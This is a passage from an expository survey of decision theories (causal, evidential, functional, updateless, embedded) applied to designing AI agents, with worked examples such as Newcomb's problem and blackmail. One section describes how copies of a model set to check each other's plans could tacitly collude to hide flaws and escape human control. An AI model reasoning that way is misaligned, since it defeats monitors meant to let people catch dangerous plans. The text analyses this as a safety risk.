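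Soares and Fallenstein give an example in which the right design depends on timing. If programmers are writing an agent that will later play the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, they should make it cooperate, because whatever they write will be in both copies. If the agent has already been copied and the programmers can change only one copy, they should make that copy defect. CDT leads to the right choice in both cases, provided that the programmers are the ones using it.

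Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, proposes a formal way to compare theories from this point of view. The paper considers a policymaker who can influence how a whole population makes decisions, perhaps through education, and measures a theory d by E(U(d)), the average utility that would result from imposing d on everybody. A company that releases thousands of copies of an agent imposes a theory on a population as an ordinary part of design.

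Sjölander defines CDT as choosing the act that would have the best average result if everyone in the population performed it. Personal decision theory instead tells each agent to choose the act that would be best for that agent, according to its model of itself. Suppose 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% abstaining, and that the better choice is worth 1 to each person and the worse choice 0. If everybody follows CDT, they all smoke and the average utility is 0.6, whereas everybody gets 1 if they all follow personal decision theory.

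Sjölander proves that personal decision theory does at least as well as any other theory, and CDT at least as well as EDT, if agents have correct models and a theory affects utility only through the acts it leads to. The result for personal decision theory is less surprising than it sounds, because an agent with a correct personal model knows exactly what it would get from each act. Many causal decision theorists would also say that an agent should use whatever it knows about itself, and Sjölander suspects that some of them have had personal decision theory in mind all along.

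The assumption that a theory affects utility only through acts fails in Newcomb's problem if the predictor can detect which theory an agent follows. Let Δ be the increase in the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing when we impose CDT instead of EDT. Under CDT, each agent gains the extra $1,000 but loses Δ × $1,000,000 on average because the predictor is more likely to expect two-boxing. So CDT does better only if Δ is below 0.001. Personal decision theory also recommends two-boxing, and does exactly as well as CDT if the predictor treats the two theories alike.

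Δ can differ greatly from the predictor's accuracy. Suppose a predictor looks only at which company made an agent, and has been right 90% of the time because some companies build one-boxers and others build two-boxers. If a company known for one-boxers secretly switches its next model to CDT, the predictor will still fill the box, and the new agents will get $1,001,000 each. Δ is zero until the predictor learns about the change. If the predictor instead reads each agent's code, Δ may be close to 1, and the switch would cost the company's agents nearly a million dollars each. The designer needs to know what predictors look at as well as how often they are right.

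Sjölander adds that agents that choose at random sometimes do best. For example, if the predictor fills the box for any agent that is at least as likely to take one box as to take both, the best agent takes both with probability one half and gets $1,000,500 on average. But Sjölander assumes that agents act independently of one another, so the results don't cover games between copies.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

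Designers may not be able to leave the problem to the agent. If CDT leads to bad results, an intelligent agent that follows CDT could notice this and rewrite its own code, but Soares and Fallenstein argue that the agent would correct only part of the problem.

Suppose someone is about to copy a CDT agent and make it play the prisoner's dilemma against the copy. If the agent leaves its code alone, both will defect and the agent will get a payoff of 1. If it rewrites itself before the copying so that it cooperates with its copy, the copy will have the new code too, and the agent will get 2. CDT recommends the rewrite because it causes the copy to cooperate.

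Now suppose the agent can rewrite itself only after it has been copied. Changing its own code won't change the copy's, so defecting still gets it 1 more whatever the copy does, and CDT recommends that it keep defecting. The copy reasons in the same way, and each gets 1. The difference comes entirely from what the rewriting can influence. An agent that starts with CDT would turn itself into one that cooperates with copies made after the rewriting and one-boxes when the predictor examines it after the rewriting. The rewritten agent would still defect against older copies and two-box when the prediction came before the rewriting.

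Following CDT could be expensive for an agent if someone has an old copy of its code. Suppose a researcher has a computer virus that will cost the researcher and a wealthy AI agent $150 million each unless the agent pays the researcher $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, CDT recommends paying, since $100 million is less than $150 million. If the researcher could tell from the code that the agent would refuse, the researcher would not release the virus. So an agent that expects someone to steal its code next week has a good causal reason to rewrite itself now so that it would refuse.

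The agent reasons differently if the researcher already has its original code and uses it to predict everything the agent will do, including whether it will rewrite itself. According to CDT, rewriting itself now can't affect what the researcher learns from the old code. If the agent is sure that the researcher will expect it to pay, committing to refuse will only raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that the agent might even pay $49 million to avoid the change that would have protected it.

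The designer can avoid this by programming the agent to refuse from the start, before anyone has seen the code. At that point the choice of code influences every later copy and every prediction based on it. So a designer who accepts CDT can have a causal reason to build an agent that doesn't follow CDT. But refusing is also risky. If a blackmailer releases the virus without predicting anything, refusing will cost the agent $50 million more than paying would.

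### Contracts and readable code

Agents that can make binding agreements may not need a special decision theory to cooperate. Suppose the players in the prisoner's dilemma sign a contract under which a lone defector pays 1.5 to the cooperator. A lone defector then gets 1.5 instead of 3, and a lone cooperator gets 1.5 instead of 0. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, so CDT recommends it.

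*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares contracts with three other arrangements: repeated play, reputations, and mediators to whom players can delegate their choice. A mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. In their experiments with language models, contracts and mediators were the most effective. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues also prove that each of the four arrangements can support any outcome that is better for every player than some Nash equilibrium of the original game. Spohn proved that such outcomes are dependency equilibria. Contracts and mediators can therefore secure many of the benefits he wanted to explain, without requiring players to treat their own acts as evidence.

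Programs that can read each other's code have another option. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate with each other if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, which says that if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. If there were a proof that both FairBots cooperate, they would find it and cooperate, so by the theorem there is such a proof. A FairBot can't be exploited by a program that defects, and it doesn't need to check whether the other program is a copy.

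These methods weaken the case for choosing a decision theory with cooperation in mind, but a contract needs someone to enforce it, FairBot needs access to the other program's code, and neither helps an agent whose blackmailer has no interest in an agreement. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, a LessWrong post, distinguishes problems in which advanced AIs agree on a better outcome from bargaining problems in which they want different ones. Greater capability may solve the first kind but not the second. For example, two agents that both follow EDT can still disagree about how to divide the gains from cooperation.

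### When cooperation between copies is dangerous

Designers sometimes want copies to defect against each other. MacDermott and colleagues note that several proposals for controlling powerful AI systems use agents to police one another, hoping that mutual defection will keep them honest. For example, one copy of a model might write a plan while another checks it for dangerous flaws. Here, reporting a flaw counts as defecting. If both copies would like to escape human control, each may prefer that neither report the other. An agent that treats its own silence as evidence that its copy will also stay silent has a reason to keep quiet, even if the two can't communicate.

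CDT wouldn't guarantee honest reports, since agents could still collude through repeated play or secret agreements. But a designer who chose EDT to help agents save money by cooperating in trade might make them worse at supervising each other, which could be a safety problem. The designer therefore has to consider whom the agents would be cooperating with and who would lose by it.

### Whether designers can choose

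Most current agents learn their behaviour rather than applying an expected utility formula written by a programmer, and they may not follow any single decision theory. MacDermott and colleagues say that both design and training influence an agent's decision theory, but this doesn't mean that developers can choose a theory and expect it to last. Tewolde and colleagues point to earlier research in which agents that learned independently in one-shot social dilemmas tended to end up defecting. If developers taught a model to cooperate with its copies and then rewarded it for its individual results in such games, it might stop cooperating.

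Whether an agent learns to cooperate with its copies depends on what training rewards and which opponents the agent faces. Cooperation may earn more than defection if the agent always plays against its current copy, but if its opponents change independently, defection earns more against each of them. Developers could therefore influence how an agent treats its copies without thinking about decision theory. Kundu and colleagues told language models how similar the other player was and found that the models already differ in this respect.

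## Choosing the output of a decision procedure: functional and updateless decision theory

A designer could make an agent cooperate with its copies and refuse blackmail by adding a separate commitment for each situation. Functional decision theory (FDT) is meant to produce the same behaviour with one rule. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, motivate it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither influences the other, but if both work, both give 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048. It would be odd to imagine one of them giving a different sum while arithmetic stayed the same. They think it is equally odd for an agent using CDT to imagine taking both boxes while an accurate predictor still expected it to take only one.

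### Intervening on a function

FDT treats an agent as carrying out a decision function F. The inputs are the agent's credences, utilities and observations, and the output is an act. If x stands for the agent's present inputs, the expected utility of an act A is

U(A) = Σ Cr(S | do(F(x) = A)) × u(A, S).

The interventionist version of CDT uses do(A) where FDT uses do(F(x) = A). CDT sets the physical act and leaves everything before it unchanged. FDT sets the function's output and everything that depends on it, including the agent's act, the acts of exact copies, and the forecasts of anyone who has worked out what the function will return. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares use the slogan "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action."

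Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. It includes ordinary causal dependence, since a clerk who writes down what a calculator shows would have written something else if the calculator had shown something else. A coincidental match does not count, so if calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colors are not subjunctively dependent, because buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the one in Tokyo.

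In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the function to both the act and the prediction. With a predictor that is right 90% of the time, one-boxing is worth 900,000 and two-boxing 101,000, as in EDT. An FDT agent can be almost certain that it will take one box and that the million is there. It still has no reason to take the extra thousand, because when it imagines taking both boxes, it imagines that the function returns "both" and that the predictor foresaw this.

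The graph for the smoking lesion has no arrow from the function to the cancer, because the lesion doesn't compute or predict what the agent will decide. Smoking is better by 1 whatever the agent's credence in cancer, so FDT recommends it. Yudkowsky and Soares support treating this problem differently from Newcomb's problem with a test that a causal decision theorist can accept. An agent that follows CDT will accept a binding promise to take a single box if it is offered before the prediction, but will refuse a binding promise not to smoke, even if it is offered before the cancer spreads. The two problems therefore differ even by CDT's own standards.

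However, they recommend that philosophers abandon the lesion case. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and the correlation that leads EDT to advise against smoking would disappear. The case of an honest researcher who asks a trading agent for $100 million is a better test. EDT recommends paying, but FDT, like CDT, recommends refusing, because the output of the agent's function affects only when the researcher sends the message, not whether there is a scandal.

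### Death in Damascus and Mount Olympus

Levinstein and Soares give the man in Death in Damascus $1,000 for surviving and charge him $1 for the journey to Aleppo. Death is a perfect predictor, so Death's location depends on the output of the man's decision function. He dies whether the function returns "stay" or "flee", but he keeps his dollar only if it returns "stay". FDT therefore recommends staying, and the recommendation doesn't change as he becomes surer of it. On Joyce's account, he ends with a credence of 0.5005 in staying and may do either, so he may pay $1 to travel to Aleppo even though he is certain to die there.

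If someone offers him an unpredictable coin for $1, FDT recommends buying it, because the coin is worth 499 on average and each city is worth nothing. EDT gives the same recommendations in both cases.

Levinstein and Soares add a third destination, Mount Olympus, because a causal decision theorist might say that instability makes these cases special. Mount Olympus costs $1,001 to climb, and anyone who dies there has a conversation with the gods worth $1,501. In this version the journey to Aleppo is free.

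| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Both cities dominate Olympus, so every standard version of CDT forbids the climb. But a man whom Death predicts perfectly will get 500 on Olympus and 0 anywhere else. FDT and EDT both recommend climbing. The paper mentions Spohn's theory, which it calls "very non-standard", as the one possible exception among versions of CDT.

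Murder Lesion is more awkward for FDT. A lesion can't change what a function returns for given inputs, so Levinstein and Soares suppose that it changes how often people shoot or refrain automatically, without consulting the function. The output matters only on the remaining occasions, when the chance of a lesion is 20%, as in the whole population. Shooting is then worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, and FDT recommends it. People who shoot may still do worse on average than people who refrain, because many of them shot automatically. Levinstein and Soares attribute this to factors outside the function's control. Two-boxers explain in much the same way why they end up poorer. Levinstein and Soares also count it against CDT that agents who follow it do worse in Murder Lesion than people who never shoot.

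The result also depends on how one draws the graph. In another of Egan's cases, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths, and believes that only a psychopath would press it. Levinstein and Soares assume that a psychopath is someone disposed to decide in certain ways. Whether the agent is a psychopath then depends on its decision function, and FDT recommends not pressing the button. If psychopathy instead bypassed the agent's reasoning, as the lesion does, they would model the case like Murder Lesion.

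### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined an agent dying in the desert. A driver will take the agent to the city only if she expects to receive $1,000 on arrival. She can't enforce the payment, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left behind is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

Once the agent is in the city, CDT recommends keeping the money, because paying will bring nothing more. EDT agrees, because the agent already knows that it is safe and paying is no longer evidence of a rescue. An agent that can foresee this can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver will probably leave it in the desert. The expected losses, seen from the desert, favour paying:

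| What the agent would do in the city | If rescued | If left behind | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $1,000 (99%) | $1,000,000 (1%) | $10,990 |
| Refuse | $0 (1%) | $1,000,000 (99%) | $990,000 |

FDT recommends paying even after the agent has arrived. EDT and CDT respond to an observation by ruling out the possibilities that conflict with it. FDT instead treats the observation as an input to the agent's decision function, and the agent chooses the function's output for that input. In the city, the input is "safely in the city". If the output for it were "refuse", the driver would probably have foreseen this, and the agent would not have received that input.

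An agent is updateless if it follows the policy that was best before it received its current information. Wei Dai proposed an updateless decision theory (UDT) on LessWrong in 2009. In a comment on an essay about FDT, Abram Demski, who works on such theories, defines UDT's aim as choosing the policy with the highest expected utility according to the agent's prior, its credences before any observation. He describes FDT as a deliberately loose name for a family of theories that includes UDT.

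Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes has the same structure as the hitchhiker problem. The predictor puts the million in its box only if it expects the agent to leave the thousand behind on seeing the million. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent who would leave the thousand gets about $990,010 on average, and one who would take it gets $11,000. EDT recommends taking both boxes because, once the agent can see the million, its choice is no longer evidence about whether the million is there. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that many philosophers would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. They suspect that the vividness of the money, or gratitude to the driver, explains the difference.

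### Counterfactual mugging

The hitchhiker who pays has at least survived, but an agent who pays in counterfactual mugging gets nothing in return. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it expects that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent hears about the arrangement after the coin has landed tails.

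EDT and CDT recommend refusing, since the agent knows that the coin landed tails and that it will get nothing for its $100. An updateless agent compares policies by their expected value before the toss. Paying on tails is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950, and refusing is worth 0, so it pays, even though it would have received the $10,000 only if the coin had landed heads.

The advice to use the prior is incomplete until someone specifies which prior an agent should use. Suppose that the predictor uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin, and counts an odd digit as tails. If the digit is odd, it could never have been even, so there is no possible course of events in which the agent receives $10,000. But someone who hadn't calculated the digit would have considered the bet favorable. An updateless agent pays if it judges policies by credences from before the calculation, but refuses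 to pay if it takes all of mathematics as known. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) treats paying in such cases as an advantage of thorough updatelessness over simpler versions of FDT. Another problem is that a real program may never have had a sensible set of credences before its first observation.

### Adding the decision rule to the graph

FDT differs from CDT in what it treats as depending on the agent and in how it treats observations. MacDermott and colleagues separate these two differences using mechanised causal graphs, which add a second variable for each ordinary one. The second variable represents the mechanism that determines how the ordinary variable responds to its causes. For a decision, the mechanism is the agent's decision rule, such as "take one box".

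In their graph of Newcomb's problem, the decision rule has an arrow to the decision and another to the mechanism of the prediction, which has an arrow to the prediction. The decision and the prediction together determine the payoff. The theories differ in what they do to this graph:

- EDT conditions on the decision. This is evidence about the rule, and so about the prediction.
- CDT intervenes on the decision, which cuts the arrow from the rule. The decision then gives no information about the prediction.
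- FDT intervenes on the rule, which changes both the decision and the prediction.

When the boxes are transparent, another arrow runs from the prediction to the decision, because the agent sees what the predictor did. EDT and CDT also condition on this observation, but FDT doesn't.

MacDermott and colleagues call a theory updateful if it evaluates a decision given the agent's observations, and updateless if it evaluates a decision rule without conditioning on them. Each kind can be evidential, causal or functional. A functional theory uses a graph in which changing a rule also changes it wherever else the same code runs. This gives six theories:

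| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both | Both | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT takes one box because the agent's rule physically influences the predictor. It defects against a copy because physically changing one copy's rule would not change the other's. Much of what FDT is known for therefore comes from evaluating rules before observations, and does not require an unusual view of dependence. Of these three problems, only the one with the copy separates FDT from updateless CDT.

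The theories also require different evidence. An agent can estimate what EDT requires by observing similar agents' choices and results. For CDT, it can run an experiment that assigns acts at random, provided the predictor doesn't foresee the assignment. FDT requires knowing what would follow if a program's code gave a different result everywhere, and no known experiment would show this. MacDermott and colleagues call this FDT's "epistemic problem" and suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute. An agent using updateless EDT can learn from observation, and they think the theory disagrees with FDT only in cases that many philosophers consider badly defined.

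### Spohn's decision and the functional theorist's function

Yudkowsky and Soares list Spohn's 2012 paper among works with ideas reminiscent of FDT, and the two theories' graphs do look alike. Both theories attribute the match between act and prediction to a common source, and both recommend taking one box for that reason. In Spohn's theory, that source is a decision, an event in the agent's mind that happens at a particular time and has ordinary effects, while in FDT it is the output of a mathematical function, which has no date or place and which any number of systems can compute.

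The calculations also differ, in that Spohn replaces the decision with a shadow arrow from the act to the prediction, while FDT leaves the function in the graph and intervenes on it. MacDermott and colleagues see some similarity between Spohn's theory and updateful FDT. They get the graph for updateful FDT by reversing the arrow between the rule and the decision, so that choosing an act changes the rule, and Spohn's shadow arrow runs in a similar direction.

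Suppose a company writes a program on Monday and copies it on Tuesday. On Wednesday the two copies, which have never been in contact, learn that they face each other in the prisoner's dilemma. FDT recommends cooperating, because a single output determines both acts, and mutual cooperation is worth 2 while mutual defection is worth 1. In Spohn's kind of model, each copy makes its own decision on Wednesday, and that decision influences only its own act. The shared code is a common cause of both decisions, like the gene in his story about smoking, so each copy should defect.

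Spohn could say that the program was committed to cooperating from Monday, before anyone copied it, just as he says that one-boxers may have been committed all along. He would then have to count a property of the code as a decision, although the program had not yet considered such a game. Even this reply fails if two civilizations that have never been in contact write programs that compute the same function. The programs share no earlier decision, but FDT still recommends cooperating.

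Spohn's theory and FDT also differ on whether an agent can reconsider its decision. In the toxin puzzle, Spohn's agent has to keep its decision closed until noon. An agent that follows FDT can recalculate at noon, so long as the scanner's result depended on what that calculation would return. It will find that "drink" goes with $10,000 and "don't drink" with nothing, so it will drink. Spohn's theory offers little guidance on counterfactual mugging, because the agent makes no decision about the payment before the toss and his models of the standard puzzles don't include an observation like seeing the coin land tails. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* therefore classifies his paper as a contribution to the theory of counterfactuals, not of updatelessness.

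Spohn's account covers fewer cases than FDT, but it has one clear advantage, which is that whether a decision happened before a brain scan and whether it influenced the scan are ordinary empirical questions. FDT needs facts about what depends on a function, and nobody yet knows how to establish those facts.

### Supposing that a function had another output

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. One is that the supposition at the centre of the theory, that F returns a given output, can be mathematically impossible. If F returns "one box" for certain inputs, an agent evaluating two-boxing has to suppose that F returns "two boxes" for the same inputs, which contradicts a mathematical truth.

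In mathematics, everything follows from a contradiction. If F can't return "both boxes", then supposing that it does implies that the opaque box is both empty and full. So the ordinary way of reasoning from impossible assumptions can't guide a choice. Schwarz adds that credences under such a supposition would be incoherent, since the agent would still be certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false.

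This matters for whether Joyce's representation theorem covers FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that it does, because the theorem applies to any theory that maximizes expected utility under a suitable kind of supposition. Schwarz replies that the theorem requires suppositions to leave the agent's credences coherent and to make the supposed act certain. In blackmail cases, FDT may not meet the second condition either. If the agent's function returned "refuse", probably nobody would blackmail the agent, so it would never actually refuse.

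Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions, and assume that the agent already has a correct graph. They consider the difficulty technical, because mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow from an unproved conjecture, even though either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. The comparison helps while the agent hasn't yet worked out what it will do, but it helps less when the agent is nearly certain of its output and still has to evaluate the alternatives.

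Soares also argues, in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), that contradictions are a normal part of choosing. If a program compares acts and performs the best one, it is contradictory for that program to perform a worse one. Schwarz suggests a simpler solution, supposing "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", which could be true because such agents could exist. He doesn't see why FDT needs the impossible supposition.

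### When two processes run the same function

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, asks how an agent could tell whether a predictor's forecast depends on the agent's function. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and the predictor knows only where the agent comes from. This predictor doesn't run or represent the agent's function, so FDT seems to recommend two-boxing. MacAskill thinks that most possible predictors are like this, and that FDT therefore fails to give the advice that was supposed to make it attractive.

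Levinstein and Soares accept the advice. They say that an agent following FDT should take both boxes in a similar example, where the predictor bases its prediction on eye colour. Spohn and Neal would agree. Demski made the same concession to MacAskill, who replied that the argument for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. MacAskill's reply is true of the evidential argument, but Spohn's argument does depend on how the predictor works.

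A deeper problem is that there may be no fact about whether a predictor has run an agent's function. MacAskill imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. They compute different functions if the sign means the same thing on both, but the same function if the foreign convention is the opposite of ours. MacAskill thinks no further fact settles which they do. He also imagines a physical process that becomes more like a predictor by tiny steps. At some step FDT must switch from recommending two boxes to recommending one, though nothing important has changed.

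*Cheating Death in Damascus* concedes that FDT needs a theory of similarity between algorithms and doesn't have one. This hardly matters for two copies of a program with the same code and inputs, because everyone will interpret the copies in the same way. It matters much more for two different AI models that reason in similar ways, or for a person who wonders how much a stranger's choice depends on their own.

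### The bomb

MacAskill's best-known objection is a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free but contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in Left because she expected the agent to take Right. She would have put no bomb there if she had expected the agent to take Left. She errs once in a trillion trillion predictions. The agent is the last person in the universe, so no one else will ever learn what it did.

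FDT recommends Left. A policy of taking Right costs $100, and a policy of taking Left costs nothing unless the predictor errs. Left is therefore the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing $100 trillion trillion. But the agent can see the bomb, so it knows that taking Left means burning to death and taking Right means losing $100. MacAskill objects that an agent that is certain what each act will bring should choose the act that brings the most, a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Schwarz makes the same complaint about an agent that could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. He calls refusing to pay "insane", because not being blackmailed is no longer one of the options.

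Demski answers that anyone who poses a decision problem should say how agents come to be in it. Among everyone who meets this predictor, those who would take Left save $100 and almost never see a bomb. MacAskill objects that judging by prior expectations gives silly results elsewhere. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus, shouldn't order avocado. Demski replies that the prior is for judging policies, and that the policy "order whichever I turn out to like" beats "always order avocado" even according to the prior.

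This answers the sandwich example but not Bomb, where the two sides simply disagree about whether the rare agent facing a real bomb should care how its policy does in other cases. Guaranteed Payoffs isn't neutral between them either, because it implies that the hitchhiker who has reached the city should keep the $1,000. Anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay must therefore reject it.

The case also doesn't specify what the predictor's simulation of the agent saw, a question raised by a commenter on MacAskill's essay. If the simulation saw an empty Left box, it would have taken Left. In that case, an agent that sees a bomb knows that the predictor has made her rare mistake, and even an updateless agent can take Right. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* settles this by stipulating that the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb.

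The same essay offers a compromise. Everyone agrees that it would be good to have committed oneself in advance to the best policy, and people can make such commitments simply by resolving to. On this view, an agent that takes Left is honoring a commitment and need not claim that the act is rational. MacAskill's similar alternative is to apply CDT separately to acts and to dispositions, so that defecting can be the right act even though a person who cooperates has the right character. The two proposals differ when an agent meets a situation that no earlier disposition covered, because the commitment in the 2026 essay extends to whatever it would have been good to commit to, including the bet on a digit of π.

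### Whether agents that follow FDT do better

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly by its results. They claim that it does at least as well as its rivals in fair problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. A problem in which someone tortures all followers of FDT is unfair, so losing there is no evidence against the theory. But Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't define fairness precisely. If an experimenter punishes anyone who acts as a follower of FDT would, the punishment depends only on behaviour, yet followers of FDT always lose.

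Schwarz adds that causal decision theorists won't accept Newcomb's problem as fair, since the outcome also depends on what is in the box. If we compare only people already facing blackmail, those who pay do better than those who refuse. If we also count how often each kind of agent gets blackmailed, refusing may do better, though this depends on the blackmailer. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, a blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens damage of $1,000,000. If she mistakenly expects payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, less than the $1,000 demanded, so FDT recommends refusing. At an error rate of 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 on average, and FDT would recommend paying.

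Schwarz uses the case of Procreation to argue that FDT can do worse than CDT. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist in misery than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. He ends up miserable, while a man who followed CDT would be childless and happy. A commenter objects that the story is inconsistent, because every ancestor would need the same reason and the chain has to begin somewhere. Schwarz replies that the father's choice need only be strong evidence of what FDT recommends, not conclusive evidence.

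Schwarz recommends that someone building an agent change what it values instead of how it decides. A CDT agent that cares about its twin's prison sentence as much as its own will stay silent, and one with enough pride will refuse to pay a blackmailer. Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks situations like that practically never arise in our world. They could arise more often for programs whose code other people can run. Changing values also has a drawback that changing the decision rule avoids, because an agent that cares about its twin will make sacrifices for it even when the twin's choice has nothing to do with its own.

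## Agents that predict their own actions

An agent using FDT has to suppose that its own program returned a different output, and nobody has a satisfactory account of such suppositions. An agent that isn't sure which program it is running could avoid them by treating each possible act as evidence about its own program, and so about any other agent whose program might be similar. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues at Google (2025) develop this idea into a theory of learning agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. They model the equilibria they define partly on Spohn's dependency equilibria.

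### An agent outside its world

In the usual theory of reinforcement learning, the agent is separate from its environment. It sends acts to the environment and receives percepts, each consisting of an observation and a reward. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, from 2000, is an idealized agent of this kind. It considers every environment that a program could generate, and gives each one a starting credence of about 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits longer than another's starts with about a thousandth of the other's credence. AIXI revises these credences as percepts arrive, and chooses the acts with the highest expected reward over the long run.

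AIXI has no beliefs about itself. It also can't form accurate beliefs about a second AIXI, because it only considers environments that an ordinary program can compute, and no ordinary program can carry out AIXI's calculations. A later variant, Self-AIXI, predicts its own acts. But it keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, so it learns nothing about the environment from noticing what it does.

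### An agent inside its world

An embedded agent has beliefs about whole universes. A universe here is a program that generates the entire sequence of acts and percepts, including the agent's own acts. Let λ be a universe and h the history so far. When the agent performs act a, it revises its credence in λ by the rule

Cr(λ | h, a) = Cr(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / Cr(a | h),

where λ(a | h) is the probability of the act in that universe. Universes in which the agent was likely to do a gain credence and the others lose it. The agent then uses the revised credences to predict the next percept.

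Meulemans and colleagues give an example with two universes, which we can turn into a prisoner's dilemma. In one universe, the agent and the other player each cooperate with probability 0.9, and in the other, each cooperates with probability 0.1. The agent thinks the universes are equally likely, and neither player influences the other in either universe. If the agent cooperates, its credence in the cooperative universe rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and its credence that the other player will cooperate becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it defects, this credence is 0.18. We got the same 0.82 for the coin of unknown bias, with the first toss in place of the agent's act.

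With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating is worth 0.82 × 2 = 1.64 and defecting is worth 0.18 × 3 + 0.82 × 1 = 1.36, so the agent cooperates. An agent that revised its beliefs only on percepts would expect the other player to cooperate with probability 0.5, whatever it did itself. Defecting would then be worth 2 and cooperating 1.

The rule for choosing comes from *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015), which extends both theories to agents that make a series of choices. In the evidential version, the agent conditions on its act, while in the causal version it intervenes on the act and revises its beliefs about the universe only when a percept arrives. Meulemans and colleagues adopt the evidential version because it makes new kinds of cooperation possible, and because the predictive models now used in machine learning estimate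 conditional probabilities and don't easily allow interventions.

They also argue that CDT is right only for an agent that is separate from the system it models. An embedded agent's choice is part of the universe's natural course, so no outside force intervenes on it. A causal decision theorist can reply that CDT doesn't require belief in such a force. Imagining an intervention is just a way of asking what an act would bring about, and Lewis and Joyce ask this about people, who are as much a part of the world as any machine. The point about machine learning is stronger, but it shows only that evidential agents are easier to build.

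An agent that follows this rule also has EDT's less attractive consequences, such as paying the honest researcher and refusing to pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker problem. It therefore resembles an FDT agent mainly in how it treats copies.

The rule for revising beliefs includes Cr(a | h), the agent's credence in its own act, which Spohn's 1977 principle excludes. But an embedded agent that plans perfectly compares its options without this credence, using only what it would expect given each act, which is all Spohn thought an agent needed. More practical versions plan a few steps ahead and use the agent's model of itself to predict what it will do after that. Even Levi would let an agent have credences about those later choices.

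### Playing against a possible copy

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent knows that its opponent is an exact copy. Meulemans and colleagues also work through a case in which the agent has to find this out. Two exact copies play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Each cares only about the current round, so neither has reason to cooperate now to be treated well later. Each starts with credence α that the other follows exactly the same policy, and credence 1 − α that the other's policy was drawn independently from a known pool of deterministic policies.

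Let c be an agent's current credence that the other player is a copy of it. If the other player is a copy, cooperating yields 2 instead of 1. If the other player is unrelated, cooperating yields 1 less than defecting, whatever that player does. The expected gain from cooperating is c − (1 − c), so the agent should cooperate when c is above 0.5. This agrees with the earlier threshold of 0.75 for the probability that the players act alike. An unrelated player who cooperates half the time will match the agent half the time, so when c is 0.5, the probability of a match is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

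The agents learn from how they have played so far. Let m be the probability that a policy from the pool would have produced one player's acts up to now. If the players are copies, they produce the observed pair of matching records with probability m, and if they are unrelated, with probability m². By Bayes' rule,

c = α / (α + (1 − α) × m).

Suppose that α is 0.1 and that each of the first four rounds of mutual defection halves m:

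| Rounds of mutual defection so far | m | Credence that the other is a copy | Next act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.18 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.31 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.47 | Defect |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.64 | Cooperate |

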